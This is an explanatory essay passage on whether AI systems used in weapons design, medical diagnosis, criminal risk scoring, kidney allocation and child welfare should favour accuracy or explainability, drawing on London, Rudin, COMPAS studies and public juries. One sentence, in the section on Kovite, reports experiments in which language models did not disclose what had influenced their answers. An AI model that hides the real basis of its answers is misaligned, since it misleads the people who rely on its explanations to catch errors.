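NNSA now uses AI for design as well as detection. In June 2026, it announced Aires Tide, an experimental vehicle for measuring the conditions a weapon would meet on the way to its target (NNSA, 2026). In *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, Williams (2026), who heads the agency, describes how scientists designed the vehicle with a leading commercial AI model running on classified computers and also used 3D printing. Williams argues that this approach takes a fraction of the usual time and money.

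Knowing why the AI suggested a particular shape matters little for such a vehicle, because engineers can simulate the design with established physics software, then build it and fly it. One successful flight provides almost no evidence of reliability, since a design that failed 95% of the time would still succeed once in 20 attempts. But if the design fails, the agency loses only a test vehicle.

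Williams also expects the government's AI platform to improve warhead designs. The US has not set off a nuclear explosion since 1992. Engineers can fly a new warhead without its nuclear material but can't detonate it, so their evidence has to come from simulations, laboratory experiments and the records of old tests. An AI-designed warhead could differ from everything in those records.

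## Medical diagnosis and the argument for putting accuracy first

Doctors can test AI in ways that weapon designers can't. A large hospital sees thousands of patients a year with the same common complaints, and a biopsy, an operation or a few months of waiting often shows whether a diagnosis was right. Medicine is therefore a good example for arguing that a well-tested system needs no explanation, and several philosophers have used it this way.

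### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2019 that medicine doesn't meet the standard that critics of black-box AI want to set. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. When London wrote, they had used lithium to stabilize patients' moods for half a century and still weren't certain why it helped.

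Explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they had a theory that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A got more lung cancer, and died more often, than those who didn't.

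London concludes that where doctors know little about causes, careful testing matters more than explanation. As Buijsman summarizes the argument, less accurate systems lead to worse outcomes for patients, and doctors have a duty to prevent harm. Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 have cancer. A black box finds 95 of the cancers and an interpretable model finds 88, with the same number of false alarms. With the interpretable model, seven fewer people get an early diagnosis, unless following its reasoning helps doctors find at least seven of the 12 cancers it misses. That is unlikely, because the model would clear those 12 people along with thousands who are healthy, and doctors would not have time to read every explanation.

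The example assumes that the interpretable model is less accurate. That is plausible for scans, but Buijsman cites four studies that found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Where an interpretable model is equally accurate, London's argument gives no reason to prefer the black box.

London also asks for much more than a good test score. He wants regulators to limit each system to the specific tasks for which it has been validated, much as they approve a drug for particular diseases. In his view, developers should test the system on data from varied settings and compare it with current practice in trials that measure results patients care about, and hospitals should keep auditing it afterward. Few of the accuracy figures cited for diagnostic AI come from trials like that. A typical test measures whether the system's outputs match the labels on old images, not whether patients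 get better, as a drug trial does.

An aspirin tablet is also the same in every hospital, while a network may depend on the scanner or the patients at the hospital that supplied its training data. Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity can undermine both efforts to make a model work in new settings and decisions that clinicians and machines make together.

### Trusting a result and acting on it

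*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) proposes a theory called computational reliabilism, under which a doctor is justified in believing a black box's result if the process that produced it yields trustworthy results most of the time. In the paper's example, an AI system calculates chemotherapy doses, and staff may trust a dose because the system is reliable, even if nobody can follow the calculation.

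Durán and Jongsma judge a system's reliability by verification and validation of the software, checks that results don't depend on quirks of the model, a record of past successes and failures, and the judgment of experts. Buijsman points out that these criteria rule out some systems that test well. A program that rated people's criminality from photographs of their faces might match its labels but would still fail, because experts know facial structure isn't a reliable sign of criminality.

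Durán and Jongsma also argue that using one algorithm to explain another doesn't remove the need for trust. If a second program draws a heat map of what the first one did, the doctor has to trust the second program, which may be just as opaque. This is a good objection to post-hoc methods such as LIME, although engineers can test an explanation method by planting faults for it to find. The objection doesn't apply to a short scoring table, which needs no second program. Durán and Jongsma do, however, add transparency to their list of signs of reliability. In one sentence they call it necessary, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that the theory doesn't require it.

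In the second half of their paper, which gets less attention, they argue that good reason to believe a result isn't yet good reason to act on it. Suppose a reliable system predicts that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. To be safe, some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. The prediction doesn't show which choice is right, and with older patients the choice depends partly on what they want. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of these arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear, starting with this gap between believing and acting.

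Doctors can discuss treatment with patients without knowing how the AI system works. They need to be able to explain the risks of each treatment, which they could do before AI existed.

### Finding bias without an explanation

Maya Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that people usually want an explanation as a means to another end, such as justifying a decision or preventing discrimination. She says they should ask for that end directly, since an explanation may not be the best way to achieve it. For example, investigators can test whether a system discriminates by comparing its results for different groups.

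A well-known American case supports her. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed that an algorithm applied to millions of patients was biased against Black Americans. Among patients with the same score, the Black patients were sicker. The algorithm predicted the cost of care, and the health system had spent less on Black patients with the same needs. The researchers had to learn what the algorithm was predicting to discover this, but they didn't have to examine the inner workings of a neural network. A hospital that knew only the scores could have detected the bias without knowing how to fix it.

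Krishnan also thinks that people confuse causes with justifications. According to *Against Interpretability*, Pedeferri's (2021) summary of her paper, she compares tracing a signal through a network to describing your neurons when someone asks for your reasons. The comparison fits a complete trace, but a selective explanation can still be useful, like the discovery that a network was detecting snow instead of wolves. Krishnan writes that her argument "does not make a decisive case for the abandonment of the concepts."

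### People as black boxes

London and others add that people can't explain their own decisions either, so demanding this of machines is unfair. A clinician who adjusts a treatment for an elderly patient with three other diseases often goes beyond what trials have tested, and may be unable to say exactly what guided her.

Kovite (2019), in *I, Black Box*, makes the same point about soldiers. A lawyer at the American Red Cross and in the Army Reserve, she starts with psychology experiments. In one, people who had memorized the word pair "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely as others to name Tide when asked for a laundry detergent. They gave many reasons for their choice but never mentioned the word pair. In another, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the researcher sometimes switched the chosen photograph for the other one and asked them to explain why they preferred it.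 They noticed the switch only a quarter of the time.

Kovite's main military example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a warning of five American missiles was false. He later gave sensible reasons: an attack with only five missiles made no sense, the warning system was new, and ground radar hadn't confirmed the launch. He also mentioned a funny feeling in his gut, and she thinks it probably influenced him more than the reasons did.

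She may be right about Petrov's mind, but his superiors could have checked each of those reasons whether or not it had influenced his decision. The same is true of an intelligence analyst's written reasons. Buijsman similarly replies to London that people explain high-stakes decisions imperfectly, but others can still judge the explanations, and people probably keep giving them because doing so improves decisions.

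Another of Kovite's cases shows how this can fail. In 2015, US forces attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, after mistaking it for a Taliban-held building, and killed about 40 civilians. Before the strike, a member of the aircraft's crew asked whether the people outside might be civilians. The reply from the ground was that the Taliban controlled the compound, so the people were hostile. That reply assumed this was the right compound, which was what was in doubt. The crew member had asked a good question, and a better answer could have stopped the attack.

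Kovite reaches the opposite conclusion to London. Because people explain their decisions so badly, she wants AI that explains its decisions better, so that commanders can find and correct its mistakes. She expects a machine to avoid circular reasoning like that at Kunduz. Her expectation looks optimistic given later experiments in which language models did not disclose what had influenced their answers.

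### The asthma patients

The standard reply to London comes from a study of pneumonia by Rich Caruana and colleagues. Researchers trained several models on hospital records to predict which patients would die. A neural network was the most accurate, but a readable model trained on the same records contained the strange rule that asthma lowered a patient's risk of death.

The pattern was real because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment kept more of them alive. Suppose that 6% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care and 20% would die without it (both figures are invented). A model that gives them a 6% risk matches the records and will score well on any test set from the same hospitals. But if doctors use its scores to decide who can go home, an extra 140 of every 1,000 asthmatic patients sent home will die.

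Caruana and colleagues therefore preferred a transparent model in which they could correct the effect of asthma. London replies that the network correctly predicted who dies under current care, and that the mistake would be to use it to predict who would die without care. He wants developers to validate a system for the exact decision it will support, and he warns that transparent models can make things worse because people mistake their associations for causes. A November 2026 review, *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer*, similarly warns that LIME and related methods don't by themselves establish a biological cause.

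London diagnoses the error correctly, and a trial in which doctors acted on the scores would have revealed it, but the evidence might have been patients' deaths. Reading the model revealed the error before the model was used on any patient. Krishnan's method would also have worked, because the difference in average scores between patients with and without asthma would have looked odd to any lung specialist. But someone would have had to think of checking asthma first. With 50 recorded conditions, there are 50 such comparisons, and 1,225 more for pairs of conditions. If a readable model is reasonably short, a specialist can see the faulty rule in it even if she had no reason to suspect one.

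The asthma case is therefore a good argument for reading a model before using it, or at least reading a simple model trained on the same records. It is a weaker argument for using the readable model on patients, because once the researchers know about the problem, they can add data on treatment, retrain the network and test it again.

### Explaining the decision instead of the system

Buijsman argues that even people who care only about outcomes have reason to want explanations. One of his reasons is oversight, since a more accurate AI doesn't always lead its users to more accurate decisions. Another is that organizations need to correct their mistakes. A patient may agree with every fact in her file and still think a decision was wrong, but she can't challenge the reasoning if nobody can explain it.

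Developers have a similar problem. Tesla's driving software once mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, probably because of the moon's color and shape, but the causes of most errors are harder to guess. Buijsman admits that knowing the cause might not help much, because developers can often fix a network only by training it further.

He makes another important concession. If an opaque system still produces better results after all these difficulties, the outcome-based argument gives no reason to reject it. He also thinks current methods can't properly explain complex systems, so a strict requirement would ban them from high-risk work. His solution is to require an explanation of the final decision and to give the AI a job that doesn't get in the way of one. He describes three examples:

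| Setting | What the AI does | Who can explain the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | Suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best reduce uncertainty | The doctor, from the test results |
| Breast cancer screening | Reads each scan independently of one radiologist; a flag from either leads to follow-up | The doctors who do the follow-up |
| Health insurance | Pays the claims it scores highly and passes the rest to staff without advice | The employee who rejects a claim |

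The screening design also improves accuracy. If the radiologist and the AI each find 80% of cancers and their misses are independent, together they find 96%, because they both miss the same cancer only 4% of the time. Their misses are unlikely to be fully independent, since some tumors are hard for anyone to see. The design also produces more false alarms. If each wrongly flags 4% of healthy women, together they flag almost 8%.

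These designs work because people get a second source of evidence before the AI's output can cause harm. They are weaker when the AI leaves something out. If the sepsis system fails to suggest the right test, the doctor can give a complete and honest explanation of a wrong diagnosis. In screening, when both readers miss a tumor, the radiologist can explain only her own reading, not the AI's. So Buijsman's approach preserves people's ability to give reasons, but the hospital still has to measure how often the AI misses something.

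### What members of the public chose

Philosophers on both sides make claims about what patients are owed, and two groups of researchers asked the public. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two citizens' juries held in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. Each jury had 18 members, chosen to resemble the English population. They spent five days hearing experts and discussing the question, then voted on which of three systems to use in each of four situations.

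| Situation | Below expert accuracy, full explanation | Expert accuracy, partial explanation | Above expert accuracy, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donated kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruiting for a job | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Dealing with offenders | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In medicine, jurors overwhelmingly chose accuracy over explanation. One group said about the kidney decision that "when you win the lottery you just need to know that you won." That is easier to accept for a patient who gets the kidney than for one who doesn't. In decisions about offenders, the system with a full explanation got the most votes, although 21 of the 36 jurors gave up some explanation for more accuracy.

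The stakes alone can't explain the difference, because strokes and criminal charges are both serious. Jurors doubted that a machine could judge whether someone would reoffend, and they thought the data were more likely to be biased. In recruitment, they saw no single best candidate for the system to identify, and they wanted rejected applicants to learn how to improve. A stroke either has happened or hasn't, and jurors recognized that doctors don't usually explain how they diagnosed one.

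The vote has some weaknesses as evidence. The organizers told jurors how accurate each system was, which real patients can't be sure of. The British data protection regulator, which helped fund the juries, acknowledges limitations in the research (ICO, 2019). The medical witnesses included a patient waiting for a kidney, but the witnesses for the other two situations were all people who might use the system, not people its decisions would affect. Doctors may also disagree with the jurors. In a survey of 170 physicians that van der Veer and colleagues cite, 88% preferred explainable AI, but nobody asked whether they would give up accuracy for it.

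In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) ran seven studies with 2,475 people in total and found that this detail of the question matters a great deal. When they asked only how important explanations were, a representative US sample of 258 people rated them 3.70 out of 5 on average, and a British sample of 246 rated them 3.68. In another study of 84 people, participants cared more about explanations when the stakes were high or the AI was allocating something scarce, such as vaccines in a shortage.

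The researchers then asked participants to move a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was the reverse. Groups of 112 and 1,344 people both favored accuracy. They favored it more strongly when the stakes were high or resources were scarce, even though those conditions also made them want an explanation more.

The lean toward accuracy was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation in both groups. This is surprising because one end of the slider was an AI that was "not at all accurate", which seems useless however well anyone can explain it. Many participants may have wanted a reasonable amount of both accuracy and explainability. The effect of high stakes was also tiny in the larger group, which is representative of the US population. These surveys therefore support a modest preference for accuracy, while the juries support a strong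 one in medicine.

### Microsoft's simulated patients

Since then, AI has become much better at diagnosis. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft, October 2026) describes a study of the company's system MAI-DxO, which Microsoft published in *Science* on October 22. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%.

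MAI-DxO coordinates several language models to act like a panel of doctors, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Pushes Toward ‘Medical Superintelligence’ in Healthcare*. King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, reported that in an earlier test it solved up to 85% of the journal's cases. The 21 physicians in that test averaged about 20%, but they couldn't use search engines, textbooks or colleagues, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that these are the core resources of modern medicine. The newer study answered part of that objection by giving physicians reference materials, and the AI still outperformed them by a wide margin.

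Simulated cases leave out much of what happens in a clinic. Someone has already collected the facts and written them down clearly, whereas a real patient may forget a symptom, lie about drinking or look much sicker than her chart suggests. Journals also select unusual cases. In an ordinary clinic, most of a system's warnings of a rare disease could be false alarms, as with the detector of rare targets. And a correct diagnosis in a simulation doesn't show that anyone's health improved.

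A study by Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center came closer to medical practice. According to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), it included actual cases from an emergency department, and the AI matched and often outperformed doctors. Angelo (2026) notes in *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians* that the model, OpenAI's o1-preview, is far behind current ones. In one case, the model correctly suggested that a patient's history of lupus, an autoimmune disease, could have caused inflammation of the heart.

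A doctor can check a suggestion like that by looking for lupus in the records and examining the heart, without knowing how the model produced it. London was writing mostly about networks that return a label or a score. Language models can also give medical reasons for a hypothesis, which makes the choice between accuracy and explanation less stark, even if those reasons don't faithfully describe the model's computation.

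Doctors will still need some way to catch the errors. At the 80% accuracy Microsoft measured, the AI would misdiagnose 200 of every 1,000 emergency cases. A doctor would have to notice each wrong diagnosis and then find the right one. That would be hard for physicians who got 47% of Microsoft's emergency cases right without the AI, unless further tests or the AI's reasons gave them new information.

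### What regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared 1,016 AI devices for clinical use by September 2024, according to *Trust in AI-assisted health systems and AI’s trust in humans*. The agency judges a medical device mainly by evidence that it is safe and effective for a stated use. This is close to what London wanted, although the evidence often falls short of the trials he describes. Updates are a problem for this approach because the evidence comes from the old version. *Trust in Medical AI* describes an FDA framework that lets makers keep improving AI products under strict safeguards, some of which apply before the product reaches the market.

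The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises doctors from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must let doctors independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on it. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyzes medical images, so a black-box model that reads scans is subject to FDA regulation as a medical device.

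This division is sensible if doctors actually review the basis. But the legal test is whether the software makes a review possible, and in the reliance experiments, people often accepted wrong advice even when they could check it.

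## Risk scores in courts and public services

The organizers of the English citizens' juries told jurors that a fully explained system for dealing with offenders would be less accurate. Researchers have measured how much accuracy an agency loses when it predicts reoffending with a model people can understand. The loss is usually small, but it depends on how they measure accuracy and how the agency uses the risk scores.

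### COMPAS and a formula with two facts

COMPAS is a commercial risk score that US courts have used in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. Its questionnaire has 137 questions, such as whether the defendant's parents ever went to jail, according to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*. Scores run from 1 to 10, and 8 or above counts as "High." Its owner, equivant, keeps the full formula secret. A defendant named Loomis challenged this secrecy before Wisconsin's Supreme Court.

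Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, found that a simple formula using only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS. They also asked 400 people online to make predictions from short descriptions of real defendants. According to *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, these people were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. Farid said that more complicated formulas never beat the two-factor one, according to Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018).

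Even 65% is not much of an achievement. The data came from Broward County, Florida, and the news organization ProPublica had compiled them with a mistake. It left out recently screened people whom it couldn't follow for two years, but only if they had not reoffended. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, calculated that this raised the reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, with little effect on COMPAS's overall accuracy. At the corrected rate, someone who predicted that nobody would reoffend would be right 64% of the time. (COMPAS is still more useful than that, because it ranks people by risk.)

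equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* objected that nobody had validated the two-fact formula on an independent sample. It also said that the risk score has only six inputs, and that most of the 137 questions concern a defendant's needs. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, give a different count. In their reading of the company's documentation, the general risk score combines two ages with three subscales, which rest on 26 questionnaire items. Outsiders therefore can't even settle how many facts go into the score.

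The documentation also describes a formula in which each year of age lowers the raw score by the same amount. To test this, Rudin and her colleagues plotted the lowest score at each age, which should belong to people with almost no criminal record. These scores fall by about 0.056 a year until age 33 and by 0.021 a year after 50, whereas the documented formula would produce a straight line. Only the company can confirm whether this reconstruction is right.

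### Rudin's case against explained black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues from cases like this that agencies should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of adding post-hoc explanations to black boxes (*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, 2018).

Cynthia Rudin argues that any explanation simpler than the black box it describes must be wrong in some cases, because one that always matched could replace the black box. A defendant can't tell whether his is one of those cases. Her example is ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS. Its reporters fitted a formula to the scores, found that race mattered in the formula, and concluded that race mattered in COMPAS. But the formula assumed a straight-line effect of age, and age and race are correlated in these data, so race may have picked up part of the age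 effect that the straight line missed.

Rudin also thinks agencies rarely need a black box. She calls it a "myth" that accuracy must fall as models become more readable, and illustrates the belief with a notional graph from DARPA. Her claim is strongest for tables of meaningful facts, such as ages and numbers of arrests. In Broward County, a list of three rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three prior offenses.

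Readable models can end up more accurate, because they help people see what is wrong with the data. Rudin helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid from records going back to the 1890s. The algorithms her team tried differed by at most 1% on any fixed version of the data. Interpreting the results and then correcting the data brought much larger gains.

Models with fewer inputs also leave less room for clerical mistakes. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, a form with 130 entries, roughly Rudin's count for COMPAS, would contain at least one mistake 73% of the time. The figure is 25% for 28 entries and 3% for three.

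### One defendant and a three-line table

*In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) used a program that learns short scoring tables from criminal records. The program searches for whole-number points that fit the data well, with a penalty for each extra line. Its table for Broward County has three lines. The example here applies that table to an invented defendant, a 29-year-old with five earlier misdemeanor charges, the latest four years ago.

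| Fact | Points available | This defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Age 31 or younger | 1 | 1 |
| Four or more earlier misdemeanor charges | 1 | 1 |
| Any charge in the last three years | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 2 |

A total of *s* points means that the probability of a new charge within two years is

1 / (1 + e^(2 − *s*)).

That gives a risk of 12% for no points, 27% for one, 50% for two and 73% for three. This defendant has two points, so their risk is 50%, a little above the average of 45.5% for the people in the data.

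The defendant's lawyer can check every line of the table. If two of the five misdemeanor charges belong to another man with the same name, the defendant loses a point and his estimated risk falls to 27%. The judge can see that the table leaves out the seriousness of the current charge and already counts his youth, so she shouldn't count his youth again. But the table doesn't show how much to add for a fact it leaves out. She may also wonder why his estimated risk will drop by almost half when he turns 32.

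### Measuring the loss

Wang and colleagues, including Rudin, compared readable models with black boxes on 12 prediction problems in each of two places, using 1,954 records from Broward County and about 250,000 from Kentucky. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who reoffended than to one who did not. Random guessing would give an AUC of 50%.

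For two-year predictions, the best readable model and the best black box differed by 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points in Broward County and by 0.7 to 0.9 in Kentucky. A gap of 1.7 points means one model puts 17 more of every 1,000 such pairs in the wrong order. For six-month predictions, the largest gap was 2.6 points.

The best readable models, however, were longer than the three-line table. One of the Kentucky models has 28 yes-or-no conditions based on 14 facts, which is too many for a judge to work through in her head, though a patient lawyer could follow them. The short tables did somewhat worse in Kentucky, so an agency that wants a table on one page may lose a little more accuracy than these gaps suggest.

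Where a model was trained affects its accuracy much more than whether it is readable or a black box. AUC for general reoffending over two years was 3.5 to 6 points lower for black boxes trained in Kentucky and tested in Broward County than for models trained locally. Readable models trained in Broward County and tested in Kentucky lost between 4.6 and 12 points. For a court that buys a national product, failing to test it on local records is therefore a bigger concern than the choice between a readable table and a black box.

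Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, in *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), tested the trade-off on two other public decisions: which Portuguese students to offer tutoring, and which Seattle-area houses tax assessors should inspect because the houses were probably worth at least $645,000. In both, the most accurate black box was right about 89% of the time and the most accurate readable model about 88%.

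But assessors can inspect only a quarter of the houses, so they need to know how many of the top-scored quarter are really that expensive. On this measure, the best black box scored 85% and the best readable model 78%. Out of every 1,000 inspections, using the readable model would waste 70 more. There was no difference for the students. An agency that looked only at overall accuracy would have missed the difference for houses, because that figure also counts the cheap houses nobody was going to inspect.

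Bell and colleagues then checked whether people understood the readable models better. For each problem, they recruited 168 people online who worked in education or real estate, and asked them to predict a model's output and name its most important feature. Participants did no better with readable models than with black boxes, and found the readable ones more confusing. Many who saw a decision tree assumed that the feature at the top mattered most, even when it didn't.

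This is a useful warning against assuming that people will understand a model from its diagram, but it is weak evidence against Rudin. Participants spent about ten minutes on the survey, and people can often guess that a model will predict another failure for a student who has already failed several times. Participants weren't checking their own files for mistakes, as a defendant's lawyer would. They also saw a black box that scored 78%, the same as the decision tree, rather than the one that did best on the housing data.

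The features a model uses have to be understandable too. In a small test, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (*Improving Explanations*, 2026) asked people how well they understood each feature in two datasets. When the researchers kept only the five most understandable of the ten most predictive features, accuracy stayed high.

### What the kidney model costs, and whom

In the United States, organ agencies offer a dead donor's kidney to patients in a fixed order of priority. The kidney deteriorates while the agency waits for someone to accept it, and nearly 30% of kidneys recovered in 2023 never reached a patient. An agency can place a kidney faster by leaving the official order, but then it passes over people with higher priority. Pollack, Daillak and colleagues built a system to recommend when to leave the order (*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, 2026).

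The system combines a decision tree with 80 if-then rules. Each estimates the probability that a patient will accept the kidney within the first 100 offers, with a range of uncertainty. The system recommends an action only when the whole range falls on one side of a cutoff and the tree and the rules don't contradict each other. In a test on 21,574 past kidneys, it settled 93.5% of cases this way. XGBoost, a black box that adds up the results of many decision trees, handled the rest. In practice, a person could decide those cases instead.

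The study assigns a penalty to each mistake, which it calls a cost. Leaving a hard-to-place kidney in the official order has a penalty of 1, because the kidney may go to waste. Taking an easy-to-place one out of order has a penalty of 0.5, because it is unfair to the people it skips. If the probability of early acceptance is *p*, the expected penalty is 1 − *p* for staying in order and 0.5*p* for leaving it, so the cutoff is two thirds. The average penalty was 0.143 per kidney, compared with 0.131 when XGBoost decided every case, an increase of 9.1%.

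| Per 1,000 kidneys | XGBoost alone | Readable rules first |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-to-place kidneys left in the official order | 77 | 87 |
| Easy-to-place kidneys taken out of order | 108 | 111 |
| Total cost | 131 | 143 |

Patients bear nearly all the harm from the readable system's extra errors, though they won't know it, while the agency gets rules it can defend to an auditor. The ten extra kidneys in the first row might have gone to people who instead stay on dialysis, and placing the three in the second row faster skips someone with higher priority. Among 2,738 better-quality kidneys that had gone to waste, the readable system flagged 1,920 for faster placement and XGBoost flagged 2,079. Not all of the additional 159 would have been transplanted, but some probably would have.

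Most of this loss looks avoidable. About two thirds of the extra cost came from the 14.2% of kidneys for which only the tree or only the rules gave a confident answer. If the agency sent those to XGBoost as well, it could still decide 79.4% of cases with readable rules, and the cost would be only about 3% higher than XGBoost's.

The 9.1% also doesn't reflect the main benefit of readable rules, which is that people can find and correct mistakes in them. The test scored every recommendation against what doctors and patients had accepted in the past, so a model that copied those decisions exactly would get a perfect score even if they were wrong. When the researchers had an AI agent compare 113 of the rules with medical literature, it suggested reversing eight. Six of those concerned donors with acute kidney injury, whose kidneys may do better than past refusals imply. Doctors still need to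 check these suggestions.

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *Algorithmic Explainability*, share Rudin's low opinion of post-hoc explanations, but they think that readable models are sometimes less accurate, in medicine and elsewhere, and that people should acknowledge this openly. The kidney study supports them. Rudin's proposal to make any organization that introduces a black box report how accurate readable alternatives are would also help here. Her stricter proposal, to ban a black box when an equally good readable model exists, would not apply in the kidney case, because the readable system did slightly worse.

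### Why there is often a readable model to find

Rudin argues that the gaps are small because a dataset usually allows many models of almost equal accuracy. She calls these the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a model simple enough to read.

Different models that predict rearrest from criminal records can be about equally accurate. The numbers of past arrests, charges and convictions measure much the same history, so replacing one with another in a model often changes few predictions. Much of what decides whether someone is arrested again, such as losing a job or moving in with a violent partner, isn't in the file, so a more complex model can improve little on a simple one. In a sample of 1,954 people, chance alone can also move a measured accuracy of 65% by about two points either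 way, so it is hard to tell which of several close models is best.

Finding a readable model can still be difficult because the number of possible rule lists is enormous. The program that produced Rudin's three-rule list uses mathematical shortcuts to eliminate most of them, and it finished in under a minute on the Broward data.

Models that are equally accurate overall can disagree about a particular person. For a 19-year-old man with no earlier charges, the three-rule list predicts an arrest, while the scoring table gives him one point and a 27% risk. Both models are readable and both were built from Broward County data, so if the county used the list, he could read a full explanation of it and still not know why the county chose it over the table.

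Models that make similar predictions can weigh the same facts differently. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, trained several accurate models on the same invented credit scores, then used a standard method to measure how much each fact mattered to each model. Some models gave more weight to late payments than to the share of available credit people used, and others did the reverse. Reading a model therefore shows how that model predicts, which may not be how the world works.

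Images, speech and text are harder to model than criminal records because their raw parts mean little alone. An age of 29 means the same thing in every file, but a gray pixel can belong to a truck or a cloud. Two people saying the same word produce different sound waves, and "guilty" means something else after "not." A model has to combine thousands of these parts into useful features before it can apply a short rule. A clear photograph, unlike a criminal record, also usually contains all the information needed for a correct answer, so making the model more complex keeps improving its accuracy.

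Rudin thinks readable models are possible here too. She describes networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of its photograph with parts of training images, such as the head of a typical sparrow, and that are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they are based on. A person can see which head the network matched, but not necessarily why it scored the two as similar.

### Allegheny County and the limits of a readable score

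Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced a child-welfare risk score in 2016. When someone calls its hotline to report suspected abuse or neglect, staff see a score from 1 to 20 and decide whether to investigate. The designers used regression, which adds up weighted facts from county records, and the county published how the model works. An outside expert can therefore question the weight given to a particular fact. But the model is much longer than a three-line table, and the person taking the call sees only the final score.

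A model can be easy to read and still rely on incomplete records. The records include families' use of public services, such as benefits and drug treatment, but not treatment at a private clinic. A family that pays for private treatment can therefore look safer than a poorer family with the same problems.

Records also depend on where officials look. Suppose 10 of every 100 children in each of two neighborhoods suffer serious harm, but investigators find eight of those cases in the first neighborhood and four in the second because they visit the first more often. A readable model trained on those records will rate the first neighborhood twice as risky. It will also pass a test on next year's records, because investigators will have produced them in the same way.

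Even a rule that was not learned from data can treat people unfairly. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of refusing a benefit to anyone unemployed for more than six months, which could exclude women on maternity leave. *Algorithmic fairness* recounts ProPublica's finding that, in Broward County, Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated higher-risk by COMPAS. Rudin and colleagues found that a model using only age, which is about as easy to read as a model can be, was as unfair as COMPAS by the same measure.

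A risk score can also predict the wrong outcome. The Allegheny score estimates the chance that a child will enter foster care within two years, which is partly a prediction of what the county and the courts will do. That outcome includes unnecessary removals and leaves out serious harm that nobody discovers. The American health algorithm that predicted the cost of care instead of patients' needs had a similar flaw.

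Judges can misread a risk score even when the model is accurate and easy to read. A judge deciding whether to hold someone before trial needs the risk for the pretrial period, which averages 109 days in Kentucky. According to Wang and colleagues, 20.4% of defendants there picked up a new charge within two years that led to a conviction, but only 5.7% did so within six months. A two-year score may still rank defendants correctly, but a judge who takes its percentage as the risk before trial will overestimate that risk several times over.

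## Laws that entitle people to reasons for decisions about them

A court or agency can make the right decision about someone and still break the law if it relies on information the person had no chance to answer. In 1977, the US Supreme Court threw out a death sentence because a Florida judge had based it partly on a confidential report that the defense never saw. The ruling did not depend on any error in the report. The Wisconsin Supreme Court wrote in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) that the state's courts later applied the same rule to lesser penalties, because no one is in a better position than a defendant to spot mistakes in a report about him.

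A right to reasons has to cover correct decisions too, since people often need the reasons to find out whether a decision was wrong. An agency that decides 99% of 100,000 cases correctly gets 1,000 wrong, and the people affected can't tell from the accuracy figure that their cases are among them. AI adds a new difficulty because the agency may have no reasons to give, as when a caseworker knows only that a person's score was 8 and not why.

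### Loomis and the secret score

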